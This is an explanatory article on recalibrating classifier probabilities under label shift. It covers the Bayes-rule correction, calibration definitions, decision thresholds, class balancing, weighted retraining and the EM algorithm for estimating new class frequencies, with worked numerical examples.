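# Recalibrating a classifier's probabilities when class frequencies change (label shift)

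## What is label shift, and what does it do to a calibrated classifier?

A probabilistic classifier takes an input, such as a chest X-ray, and outputs a probability for each class, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". These probabilities depend on both the input and how common each class was in the classifier's training data. Label shift occurs when the classes later become more or less common but the inputs in each class look the same as before. The classifier's probabilities are then wrong in a predictable way, and they can often be corrected without collecting new labels.

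The usual illustration is a diagnostic model during an outbreak. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a clinic that trains a pneumonia detector in August on the past year's X-rays, when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. The detector flags about 0.1% of patients for several months, then 5% in January. Since the detector is the same, the patient population must have changed. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the real rate is even higher than 5%, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare should underestimate its probability in doubtful cases.

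As an invented example, suppose that 1% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and that a certain X-ray finding appears in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. Out of 10,000 patients, 100 are sick and 90 of them have the finding, while 9,900 are healthy and 990 of them have it. So 90 of the 1,080 patients with the finding are sick, and a good model outputs 8.3% for them. Then an outbreak raises the share of sick patients to 10%. The finding still appears at the same rates in sick and healthy patients, but out of 10,000 patients, 900 sick ones and 900 healthy ones now have it. Half of the patients with the finding are now sick, but the model still outputs 8.3%.

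### Source, target and the classifier's output

The labelled data come from the source distribution, p, and the classifier is used on data from the target distribution, q. For an input x and a class y, p(y) is the share of class y in the source, p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs within that class, and p(y|x) is the probability of the class given the input. Only the inputs are available from the target. In January, the clinic has a week of new X-rays but no confirmed diagnoses for them.

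The class weight w(y) = q(y)/p(y) measures how common a class is in the target relative to the source. In the invented clinic, it is 0.10/0.01 = 10 for the sick and 0.90/0.99, about 0.91, for the healthy. Every class in the target must also occur in the source. Otherwise, its weight would require dividing by zero, and the labelled data would contain no examples of it.

The weights can differ from 1 even without an outbreak. Lipton and colleagues point out that developers commonly train vision systems on equal numbers of each class, although classes are rarely equally common in practice. Such a system is under label shift from its first day of use.

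Most of the classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which compute one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

p̂(y = i | x) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves them unchanged. Adding a constant to one class's logit multiplies the odds of that class against each other class by a fixed factor.

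### What it means for probabilities to be calibrated

A probability is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted event happens. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table of rain forecasts from 1920. Fifteen of the forecasts put the chance of rain between 40 and 49%, and it rained after eight of them, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little low. Two outcomes leave only one probability to check, but with more classes "matching" can be defined in several ways, and three definitions are in common use.

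*Top-label calibration*, the weakest form, concerns only the highest probability in the vector, which is the classifier's confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard explanation that of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. *Classwise calibration* requires that, for each class i, a share s of the inputs given probability s for that class belong to it. *Canonical calibration*, the strictest form, requires that among all inputs given the same full vector of probabilities, the frequency of each class equal its entry in the vector. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists "joint", "full" and "strong" calibration as other names for it. Many authors treat "confidence calibration" and "top-label calibration" as synonyms, but *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary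 reductions* (2021) uses "top-label calibration" for a stricter condition, which must hold separately for each predicted class.

An example from Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, separates canonical calibration from the other two. A classifier for three classes produces six different vectors, all equally often:

| Output for classes 1, 2 and 3 | How often each class occurs |
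|---|---|
| 10%, 60%, 30% | 0%, 70%, 30% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 20%, 20%, 60% |
| 30%, 60%, 10% | 40%, 50%, 10% |
| 30%, 10%, 60% | 20%, 20%, 60% |
| 60%, 10%, 30% | 70%, 0%, 30% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% |

The confidence is always 60%, and the most likely class is correct 60% of the time on average over the six rows, so top-label calibration holds. Classwise calibration also holds. For example, class 1 has probability 10% in the first two rows, where it occurs 0% and 20% of the time, which averages to 10%. The other entries average out in the same way. Yet all six vectors are wrong, and the errors cancel only because the two weaker definitions pool different rows together. Classwise calibration is usually the stronger of those two, but it does not quite imply the other. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a classwise calibrated classifier that is correct on only 7 of the 20 inputs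 to which it gives a confidence of 0.4.

The difference matters under label shift because the correction rescales each entry of the vector by its own class weight, which can turn a small error in the source into a large one in the target. In the table, each class makes up a third of the source. If class 2 grows to 80% of the target and the others shrink to 10% each, the correction turns the 10% for class 2 in the fifth row into 47%. Class 2 never occurs among those inputs in the source and, under label shift, still doesn't in the target, so the error grows from 10 percentage points to 47.

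Canonical calibration is also very hard to check. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of examples needed to distinguish a canonically calibrated classifier from one that is far from calibrated grows exponentially with the number of classes. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* puts the practical limit at four or five classes. So researchers mostly report weaker forms of calibration.

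### Two ways to measure it

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions by confidence into M bins, and within each bin B compares the average confidence, conf(B), with the share of correct predictions, acc(B):

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with 30 predictions in five bins. In the fullest bin, the average confidence is 0.75 but only 5 of 11 predictions are correct, a gap of 0.30. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each, and here it is 0.21. The ECE depends on the choice of bins. It is also zero for a useless model that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies, because that model is calibrated. A classwise version averages the same kind of gap over the classes.

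Negative log likelihood (NLL) needs no bins. It is the average, over labelled examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class:

NLL = −(1/n) Σₖ log p̂(yₖ | xₖ)

The loss is 0.22 when the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.8, and 4.6 when it gives 0.01. Expected NLL is lowest when the classifier outputs the true p(y|x), so the constant model does badly. But NLL reflects both calibration and how well the outputs separate the classes. In a ten-example exercise by Silva Filho and colleagues, an NLL of 1.12 splits into 0.29 from miscalibration and 0.83 from giving the same output to inputs of different classes. NLL is therefore a good quantity to minimise when fitting a calibration method, but an imperfect measure of how calibrated a model is.

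A classifier may be poorly calibrated even on the source data. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that a 110-layer network's average confidence was far higher than its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, while an older 5-layer network was close to calibrated. The usual remedy is to adjust the outputs after training, using labelled source data that the network did not train on.

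But a classifier that is perfectly calibrated on the source loses its calibration under label shift, because calibration is defined relative to a particular distribution. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) note in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that in general no classifier can be calibrated for two samples that differ by such a shift. In the invented clinic, the unchanged model has an ECE of exactly zero before the outbreak and 0.084 during it.

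### Label shift, covariate shift and concept shift

The joint distribution p(x, y) of inputs x and classes y factorises as either p(y) p(x|y) or p(x) p(y|x). The name of a shift depends on which factor stays fixed.

Under label shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of features within each class, p(x|y), stays the same, so the new joint distribution is q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y). The outbreak and a clinic's winter influenza season are both examples. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, prevalence shift, target shift or class-prior change.

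Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each class given the input stays the same, so q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x). González and colleagues give the example of Twitter raising its limit from 140 to 280 characters in 2017. A program that classifies tweets about a politician as favourable or unfavourable then receives longer tweets, but their length alone doesn't make them more likely to be favourable.

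Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and classes. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of an online machine-learning textbook, gives the example of American names for soft drinks. These vary by region, so the right label for the same drink depends on where it is being named. Job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over time.

Label shift changes p(y|x), even though an outbreak does not alter what it means to have pneumonia. For the patient with the finding, the probability of pneumonia rose from 8.3% to 50%. A change in p(y|x) therefore counts as concept shift only if new class frequencies do not account for it. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) handles this by defining concept shift in diagnosis-like problems as a change in p(x|y) with p(y) fixed.

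Label shift and covariate shift coincide when the classes never overlap, meaning that each input can belong to only one class. New class frequencies then change the mix of inputs but leave p(y|x) at 0 or 1. González and colleagues treat this as an ambiguity in the definitions, but it is harmless for recalibration because there are no intermediate probabilities to correct. The two assumptions conflict only when the input leaves some doubt about the class, because the true probabilities then change under label shift but stay the same under covariate shift.

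### Predicting causes and predicting effects

Unlabelled data alone often cannot show which assumption is right, so the choice has to rest on knowledge of how the data arise. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) is an influential guide to this choice. It assumes that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect is independent of how often the cause occurs, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other.

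Whether covariate shift or label shift is the natural assumption depends on the direction of causation. In causal prediction, the input causes the class. The mechanism is p(y|x), which should stay the same when the distribution of inputs changes, so covariate shift is the natural assumption. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give the example of credit card fraud, where the card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In anticausal prediction, the class causes the input. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. Label shift is the natural assumption here because the mechanism, p(x|y), should stay the same when sevens become more common. Medical diagnosis is usually anticausal too, because diseases cause symptoms.

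This is a heuristic that assumes no hidden third factor influences both input and class, and that someone knows which of the two causes the other. In medical imaging, the causal direction can depend on where the labels came from. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) places prevalence shift under anticausal tasks, and says one source of it is the proportion of sick and healthy subjects that a study's designers chose. Under causal tasks it lists "annotation shift", a change in p(y|x) that comes from the annotators' policy or experience and may require relabeling part of the data. The causal direction is also unclear in the pneumonia example, because the labels that Lipton and colleagues describe record whether a physician diagnosed pneumonia. If physicians make that diagnosis by reading the same X-ray, then the image is a cause of the label, and a change in how they read X-rays could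 change p(y|x) with no change in the disease.

### Detecting, estimating and correcting

Lipton and colleagues split the practical problem into three tasks: detecting a shift, estimating its size, and correcting the classifier. Estimating class frequencies in an unlabelled set is also a research field in its own right, called quantification. All of this requires some assumption about what source and target have in common. Under label shift, the unlabelled inputs can be enough to reveal the new class frequencies. In the invented clinic, the finding appears in 10.8% of patients before the outbreak and 18% during it, and the rate can be 18% only if 10% of patients are sick.

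Neither counting nor averaging the model's predictions gives the correct frequency of disease during the outbreak. Counting the patients whose predicted probability of disease exceeds one half gives zero, both before the outbreak and during it. Averaging the probabilities gives the correct 1% before the outbreak, but only 1.6% during it, when the true figure is 10%. The average would be correct if the probabilities were already calibrated for the target, but correcting them requires the class frequencies we are trying to estimate. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves that a perfect method for calibrating on the target would yield the class frequencies, and that a perfect method for estimating class frequencies would yield calibrated probabilities.

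## How should a probability change when the new class frequencies are known?

A clinic that knows how common a disease has become, for example from a national survey, can correct its classifier's probabilities with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each class by that class's weight, w(y), and divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results sum to 1. If the clinic does not know the new frequencies, it has to estimate them first and then apply the same correction.

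Suppose 10% of patients in the source have a disease, and a test flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. Out of 10,000 patients, the test flags 800 of the 1,000 sick and 900 of the 9,000 healthy. A flagged patient is sick with probability 800/1,700, or 0.471, and an unflagged one with probability 200/8,300, or 0.024. In the target, 30% of patients are sick. At the same rates, the test flags 2,400 sick patients and 700 healthy ones out of 10,000, so the probability of being sick rises to 0.774 for a flagged patient and 0.087 for an unflagged one.

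### Deriving the correction

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the general formula by writing Bayes' rule twice, once for each distribution:

p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y)

q(x|y) = q(y|x) q(x) / q(y)

Under label shift the two left-hand sides are equal. Equating the right-hand sides and solving for q(y|x) gives

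q(y|x) = [p(x)/q(x)] · w(y) · p(y|x)

The factor p(x)/q(x) is the same for every class, and the probabilities must sum to 1, so

q(y|x) = w(y) p(y|x) / Σⱼ w(j) p(j|x)

The correction doesn't require a model of p(x|y), which would be very hard to build for images. The denominator equals q(x)/p(x), the factor by which the frequency of such inputs has changed. In the example, the weights are 3 for the sick and 0.778 for the healthy, so the denominator for flagged patients is 3 × 0.471 + 0.778 × 0.529 = 1.82. This matches the increase in the share of patients whom the test flags, from 17% to 31%.

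With two classes, odds are easier to work with because the denominator cancels. The correction multiplies the odds of disease by w(sick)/w(healthy) = 3/0.778 = 3.857. A probability of 0.50 has odds of 1, which become 3.857, giving a new probability of 0.794. A probability of 0.20 has odds of 0.25, which become 0.964, giving a new probability of 0.491. With more classes, the odds of class i against class j change by the factor w(i)/w(j).

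For a neural network, the same correction adds log w(i) to the logit of each class i, since exp(zᵢ + log w(i)) = w(i) exp(zᵢ). For every patient in this example, it adds 1.10 to the logit for "sick" and subtracts 0.25 from the logit for "healthy". Calibration methods that fit a bias term for each class also add one constant per class to the logits.

The two-class correction never changes the order in which a classifier ranks patients, so it leaves the AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one) unchanged. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) uses this to check the label-shift assumption. If the AUC differs between source and target, the change cannot be pure label shift. With three or more classes, the correction can change the order. Two inputs with the same probability for class 1 may get different corrected probabilities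 for that class, because the rest of their probability is spread differently over the other classes.

### Why calibrated probabilities are enough

The derivation used the true p(y|x), which no real classifier outputs exactly. But if a classifier is canonically calibrated on the source, its corrected outputs will be calibrated on the target.

Let f(x) be the classifier's vector of probabilities and s one of the values it can take. Canonical calibration means that p(y | f(x) = s) = s_y for every class y. Since f(x) depends only on x, label shift implies that the share of class y receiving the vector s is the same in source and target. The derivation above therefore still works with "f(x) = s" in place of x:

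q(y | f(x) = s) = w(y) s_y / Σⱼ w(j) s_j

The right-hand side is the corrected output, and the left-hand side is how often class y occurs among the target inputs that receive that output. If several vectors s lead to the same corrected output, which can happen when a class has weight zero, the class frequencies are the same for each of them and so for all of them together. Sun, Song and Hero (2023) give this argument for two classes in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) prove a version for any number of classes in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, where s is a bin of similar vectors.

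The proof does not use the true p(y|x), so the result holds even if the classifier is quite inaccurate. For example, a constant model that always outputs p(y) has the corrected output q(y), which is calibrated on the target.

A less extreme case shows why the result is not obvious. Suppose the 1,700 flagged patients fall into two groups of 850 that the test does not distinguish, with 170 sick patients in one (20%) and 630 in the other (74%). In the target, these shares become 49% and 92%. Their simple average is 70%, but the corrected output is 77%. That is right for flagged patients as a whole, because the sicker group has grown from half to two thirds of them, but it is wrong for each group separately. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) states more generally that calibration controls averages, not individual probabilities.

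Top-label calibration is not enough. Suppose a classifier for classes A, B and C outputs two vectors, each for half of the source:

| | Source output (A, B, C) | Source truth | Corrected output | Target truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 60%, 10%, 30% | 20%, 60%, 20% | 20%, 20%, 60% |
| Group 2 | 60%, 10%, 30% | 60%, 30%, 10% | 20%, 20%, 60% | 20%, 60%, 20% |

In the source data, the classifier always predicts A with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Its average output also matches the class frequencies, which are 60% for A and 20% each for B and C. In the target data, the frequencies are 20% for A and 40% each for B and C, so the weights are 1/3, 2 and 2. After a correction with exactly these weights, the classifier's confidence is still 60%, but its predictions are right only 20% of the time. It had always confused B with C, but this did not make its confidence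 inaccurate until those classes became common.

Smaller errors can grow too. In the medical example, suppose the classifier outputs 2% for a group in which 3% are sick. The correction gives 7.3%, but the right answer is 10.7%, so an error of 1 percentage point grows to 3.4. Near a probability of 1, errors shrink. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that, within a bin, the target calibration error, summed over classes, is at most 2κ times the source error plus a term for errors in the weights. κ is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest nonzero one, which is 3.857 in the example.

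Sun and colleagues used a simulation to compare the effects of calibrating and correcting for the shift. The two classes were equally common in the source, one of them fell to 10% in the target, and the classifier's probabilities were too close to one half. With 1,000 labelled source examples and 100 labelled target examples, the mean squared error was 0.029 after calibrating on the source without correcting, 0.035 after correcting without calibrating, and 0.013 after doing both. Calibrating from scratch on the 100 target examples gave 0.060, so the target labels were far more useful for estimating the class frequencies than for refitting the probabilities.

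### Decision thresholds and costs

Probabilities usually feed into a decision, such as whether to treat a patient. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the best threshold from the costs of the two kinds of error. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing, treating a healthy patient costs a, and leaving a sick one untreated costs b. For a patient who is sick with probability P, treatment has an expected cost of (1 − P)a and no treatment has an expected cost of Pb. Treatment is the better choice when

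P ≥ a / (a + b)

This threshold does not depend on the class frequencies, so it stays the same when they change, provided that P is the corrected probability. With equal costs the threshold is 0.5, so a flagged patient should go untreated in the source, where the probability is 0.471, and receive treatment in the target, where it is 0.774.

An alternative is to leave the probabilities unchanged and move the decision threshold. When false positives and false negatives are equally bad, Silva Filho and colleagues set the new threshold at r/(r + r′), where r is the ratio of positives to negatives in training and r′ is the ratio in use. In the example, r is 1/9 and r′ is 3/7, so the threshold is 0.206, which is the uncorrected probability that the correction would turn into 0.5.

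But a moved threshold is right for only one set of costs, and costs can differ from case to case. In an example from Elkan, a bank gains 2% of a legitimate card payment by approving it and loses the whole amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a payment is worth $20 to the bank if the payment is fraudulent and costs it $20 if the payment is legitimate. The bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 15.5%, but a $1,000 payment when it exceeds 3.8%. With corrected probabilities, the bank can apply the right threshold for each payment's size.

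Thresholds tuned by trial and error are also unreliable when class frequencies change. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that decision rules optimised on development data did not generalise when the prevalence changed. Choosing the most probable class from recalibrated scores gave optimal accuracy whatever the prevalence.

Correcting the probabilities sometimes raises accuracy only slightly. Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on equal numbers of two artificial classes and tested it on sets with other proportions. When one class made up 10% of the test set, correcting with the true frequencies raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. At 40%, accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 90.6%. The correction changes the predicted class only for inputs near the decision boundary, so accuracy understates how far off the probabilities were.

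### Case-control studies and balanced training sets

Often the people who build the training set cause the shift themselves. In a case-control study, researchers might recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people, although the disease is much rarer in the population. The same test then gives very different probabilities:

| Share of patients who are sick | Odds multiplier, relative to 10% | Probability if flagged | Probability if not flagged |
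|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.091 | 0.075 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.471 | 0.024 |
| 30% | 3.857 | 0.774 | 0.087 |
| 50% | 9 | 0.889 | 0.182 |

A model trained on the case-control data would output a probability of 0.889 for a flagged patient. For a clinic where 10% of patients are sick, dividing the odds by 9 gives the corrected probability of 0.471.

Developers who balance their data typically discard examples of the common class. If they keep a random fraction β of that class, the correction is to multiply the predicted odds of the rare class by β. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) notes that this formula is exact for a perfect model but doesn't account for the model's errors.

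The correction also assumes that balancing changed only the class frequencies. Random deletion satisfies this assumption. It fails for SMOTE, a popular method that creates artificial examples by interpolating between real ones of the rare class. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, reports that the correction repairs probabilities after random deletion but not after SMOTE, because SMOTE changes p(x|y). Recalibrating the SMOTE models on held-out labelled data reduced their average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.061 to 0.021.

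In Liu's results, balancing by deletion raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395 on a dataset with 70 common examples for each rare one. The changed class frequencies could account for the whole increase, because a model that learned nothing from balanced data would output about 50% for everyone when only 1.4% are positive, an error of nearly 0.49. Liu attributes most of the increase to the tiny training set that remained, about 50 examples, because a model trained on a random subsample of that size did equally badly. But that subsample was also balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of having few examples from the effect of changing the class frequencies.

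Elkan considers balancing as a way to make a classifier treat some errors as worse than others. If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold is 0.2. Training on only a quarter of the negatives moves that threshold to 0.5, which standard methods use. But Elkan advises against this for decision trees and Bayesian classifiers, because balancing has little effect on what they learn. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and computing the decisions from the probabilities.

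The source frequencies in the correction should be those of the data on which the outputs are calibrated, which may not be the training data. Suppose a developer trains on balanced data and then calibrates on held-out patients of whom 10% are sick. The output for a flagged patient is now 0.471, which is already correct for a clinic with that prevalence. Dividing the odds by 9 to correct for the balanced training data would wrongly lower the probability to 0.090.

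Some models have no known source frequencies, such as those that choose among options supplied by the user without training on the task. For these models, *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) substitutes the model's average output on a set of unlabelled development examples. On two collections of texts, this average differed considerably from the true class frequencies because the models were biased towards certain labels.

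### Classes missing from the source

The correction removes a class that has disappeared from the target by giving it weight zero, but it cannot add a class that was missing from the source. A calibrated classifier gives a missing class probability zero for every input, and multiplying by any weight leaves that probability at zero. Even if a survey shows that 5% of patients now have a new disease, the source data contain no information about which patients have it. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) exclude such classes from the calculation in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*.

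The same problem can affect a single input. Iqbal and colleagues found that Jev, a commercial model, sometimes gave the correct option a probability of exactly zero, which reweighting cannot change.

### Retraining on weighted examples

The main alternative is to train the classifier again, with each source example weighted by w(y). The negative log likelihood (NLL) becomes

−(1/n) Σₖ w(yₖ) log p̂(yₖ | xₖ)

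In the medical example, each sick patient has weight 3 in the loss and each healthy one has weight 0.778. The expected weighted loss on the source equals the expected unweighted loss on the target. For a given x, the outputs that minimise it are proportional to w(y) p(y|x), as in the Bayes correction. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function, weighted training and the Bayes correction therefore give the same probabilities.

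Retraining with class weights and the Bayes correction give different results when the model is too simple to fit the data. A straight line fitted to a curve must be wrong somewhere, and the weights influence where. Retraining can then find a better line for the target, while the Bayes correction can only rescale the old line's outputs. But retraining needs the original data and must be repeated at every shift. Sun and colleagues note that the correction doesn't need the source data, which may be private, as long as the source frequencies and a calibration function are available.

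Weighting the training examples by class may have hardly any effect on large neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with 17 different weightings, from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data the share of images classified as dogs no longer depended on them. For each weighting, they combined nine training runs by majority vote. On average, 82% of the resulting models agreed on a test image, while runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. A language model trained to recognise paraphrases behaved similarly.

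The likely reason is that such a network can classify every training example correctly, so it has no errors to trade off between classes. For linear classifiers on separable data, training has been proved to converge towards the boundary with the widest margin, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later developed a theory that explains Byrd and Lipton's observations using these margins and the dynamics of gradient descent.

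The finding is limited because the language model took over 100 passes to settle, while developers usually stop after three or four, when the weights still matter. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. The strength of the correction therefore depends on the length of training and the size of the penalty, which are unrelated to class frequencies. Byrd and Lipton also measured which class the networks predicted, not whether their probabilities were calibrated. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, and Alexandari and colleagues both cite the result as a drawback of retraining.

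Discarding examples, unlike weighting them, did change the networks' predictions. Similarly, in Liu's tree ensembles, discarding common examples raised the average ECE from 0.052 to 0.186, while duplicating rare ones raised it only to 0.064 and balanced class weights only to 0.058. Liu concludes that the harm comes from altering the training data and not from rebalancing the loss, but duplication also alters the data, and it raised the ECE only slightly more than the weights did. It is more plausible that these ensembles, like the networks, fit their training examples so closely that counting some of them more heavily changes little.

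## How does the EM algorithm find the new frequencies without labels?

The EM algorithm starts with the source frequencies as its estimate of the target frequencies. It uses this estimate to correct the classifier's probabilities for every target input, then averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate. It repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing. The only target information it needs is the classifier's outputs.

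The method comes from satellite mapping. In 2001, Saerens and colleagues wanted to assign each of the 1.44 million pixels in a Landsat image to one of 11 types of land cover. An expert would mark a fixed number of training pixels for each type, although the true shares ranged from 0.1% for coniferous forest to 29.7% for cultivated land. The shares differ from one map to the next, and nobody knows them until the map is finished. Saerens and colleagues published the general method in 2002.

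Peters and Walker (1976) had already studied the same iteration for NASA in *The Numerical Evaluation of the Maximum-Likelihood Estimate*, but their version requires the distribution p(x|y) of every class. The later work replaced these distributions with a classifier's outputs. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still counts maximum likelihood as one of the two leading approaches that leave the classifier unchanged, along with using a confusion matrix.

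### The likelihood of unlabelled data

The likelihood of a set of candidate frequencies is the probability that they give to the observed data. A target input xₖ comes from class i with probability q(i), so its overall probability is Σᵢ q(i) p(xₖ|i). For N independent inputs, the log-likelihood is

log L(q) = Σₖ log Σᵢ q(i) p(xₖ|i)

As in the correction for known frequencies, Bayes' rule on the source replaces p(xₖ|i) with p(i|xₖ) p(xₖ) / p(i). This splits the log-likelihood into two parts:

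log L(q) = Σₖ log p(xₖ) + Σₖ log Σᵢ [q(i)/p(i)] p(i|xₖ)

The first part does not depend on q, so it does not affect which frequencies are best. The second part contains only the candidate frequencies, the source frequencies and the classifier's outputs. Its inner sum is the denominator of the Bayes correction.

In the medical example, the test flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, so if a share q of target patients is sick, it should flag a share 0.1 + 0.7q of all target patients. It actually flags 31%, so the average log-likelihood per patient is, up to a constant,

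0.31 log(0.1 + 0.7q) + 0.69 log(0.9 − 0.7q)

This is highest when 0.1 + 0.7q equals 0.31, which gives q = 0.3. The maximum is easy to find by algebra when a test has only two results. But a neural network gives a different output for almost every input, so there is no general formula for the maximum.

### Deriving the two steps

If the target labels were available, the best estimate of each class's frequency would be the share of inputs in that class. Expectation-maximisation (EM) replaces each missing label with the probability of each class, computed from the current frequency estimates.

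Let zₖᵢ be 1 if input k belongs to class i and 0 otherwise. With known labels, the part of the log-likelihood that depends on q would be Σₖ Σᵢ zₖᵢ log q(i). The expectation step replaces zₖᵢ with its expected value under the current frequencies, which is the corrected probability of class i for input k. Let Nᵢ be the sum of these probabilities over all inputs. The maximisation step then has to find the frequencies that maximise

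Σᵢ Nᵢ log q(i), subject to Σᵢ q(i) = 1

With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, the maximum satisfies Nᵢ/q(i) = λ for every class. The Nᵢ add up to N and the frequencies add up to 1, so λ = N and q(i) = Nᵢ/N. The new frequency of a class is therefore its average corrected probability.

The full algorithm is:

1. Run the classifier once on all N target inputs and store its outputs p(i|xₖ). Set q_old(i) = p(i).
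2. Correct every output with the current frequencies: q_old(i|xₖ) = [q_old(i)/p(i)] p(i|xₖ) / Σⱼ [q_old(j)/p(j)] p(j|xₖ).
3. Average the results: q_new(i) = (1/N) Σₖ q_old(i|xₖ).
4. Replace q_old with q_new and return to step 2, until the frequencies barely change.

The algorithm returns both the estimated frequencies and the corrected probabilities. With K classes, the computation in each round is proportional to K × N and, as Alexandari and colleagues note, does not depend on the size of each input. For the Landsat image, each round updates about 16 million probabilities.

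### Why one round is not enough

In the medical example, the algorithm starts from the uncorrected outputs and proceeds as follows:

| Round | Current frequency of disease | Probability if flagged | Probability if not flagged | Average over patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.471 | 0.024 | 0.163 |
| 2 | 0.163 | 0.608 | 0.041 | 0.217 |
| 3 | 0.217 | 0.689 | 0.058 | 0.254 |
| 4 | 0.254 | 0.731 | 0.070 | 0.275 |
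| Limit | 0.300 | 0.774 | 0.087 | 0.300 |

The first average, 0.163, is too low because the outputs are still based on the source frequency of 10%. Each flagged patient adds 0.471 to the count of the sick instead of the correct 0.774. But the average is above 10% because the test flags more patients than it did in the source. Correcting the outputs with 0.163 raises every patient's probability, which raises the next average, and so on. The averages converge to 0.300, where the average equals the frequency used to compute it.

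With two classes, some algebra shows how far each round moves:

q_new − q_old = q_old (1 − q_old) × (slope of the average log-likelihood at q_old)

At a frequency of 0.1, the slope is 0.69, so the first step is 0.09 × 0.69, or about 0.06. Every step increases the likelihood, and the estimate stops changing when the likelihood reaches its maximum.

### Why local maxima cannot trap the algorithm

The likelihood has no local maxima apart from its global one, because its logarithm is concave. Saerens and colleagues had warned in 2002 that EM might stop at a merely local maximum, although this never happened in their simulations.

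Any local maximum of the log-likelihood is also a global maximum, because the log-likelihood is concave. For fixed classifier outputs, the inner sum Σᵢ [q(i)/p(i)] p(i|xₖ) is linear in the new frequencies q(i). The logarithm of a positive linear function is concave, and so is a sum of concave functions. The allowed frequencies, which are non-negative and add up to 1, form a convex set, so the straight line between any two allowed points stays within the set. If some point had a higher likelihood than a local maximum, concavity would keep the log-likelihood along the line between them at or above a straight ramp from the lower value to the higher one. The log-likelihood would then rise immediately from the local maximum, which is a contradiction.

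Peters and Walker had already noted the concavity for known class distributions, and Alexandari and colleagues proved it for classifier outputs. The proof doesn't require the outputs to be accurate, so there is still only one peak with a badly calibrated classifier, though it may be at the wrong frequencies.

It remains to show that EM climbs to this peak. Write rₖ(i) for the corrected probabilities under the old frequencies. For any candidate q, the concavity of the logarithm (Jensen's inequality) gives

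log Σᵢ [q(i)/p(i)] p(i|xₖ) ≥ Σᵢ rₖ(i) log { [q(i)/p(i)] p(i|xₖ) / rₖ(i) }

The two sides are equal when q is the old estimate. The averaging step chooses the q that maximises the right-hand side summed over all inputs, so this sum cannot fall. The log-likelihood is always at least as large as the sum, so it cannot fall either.

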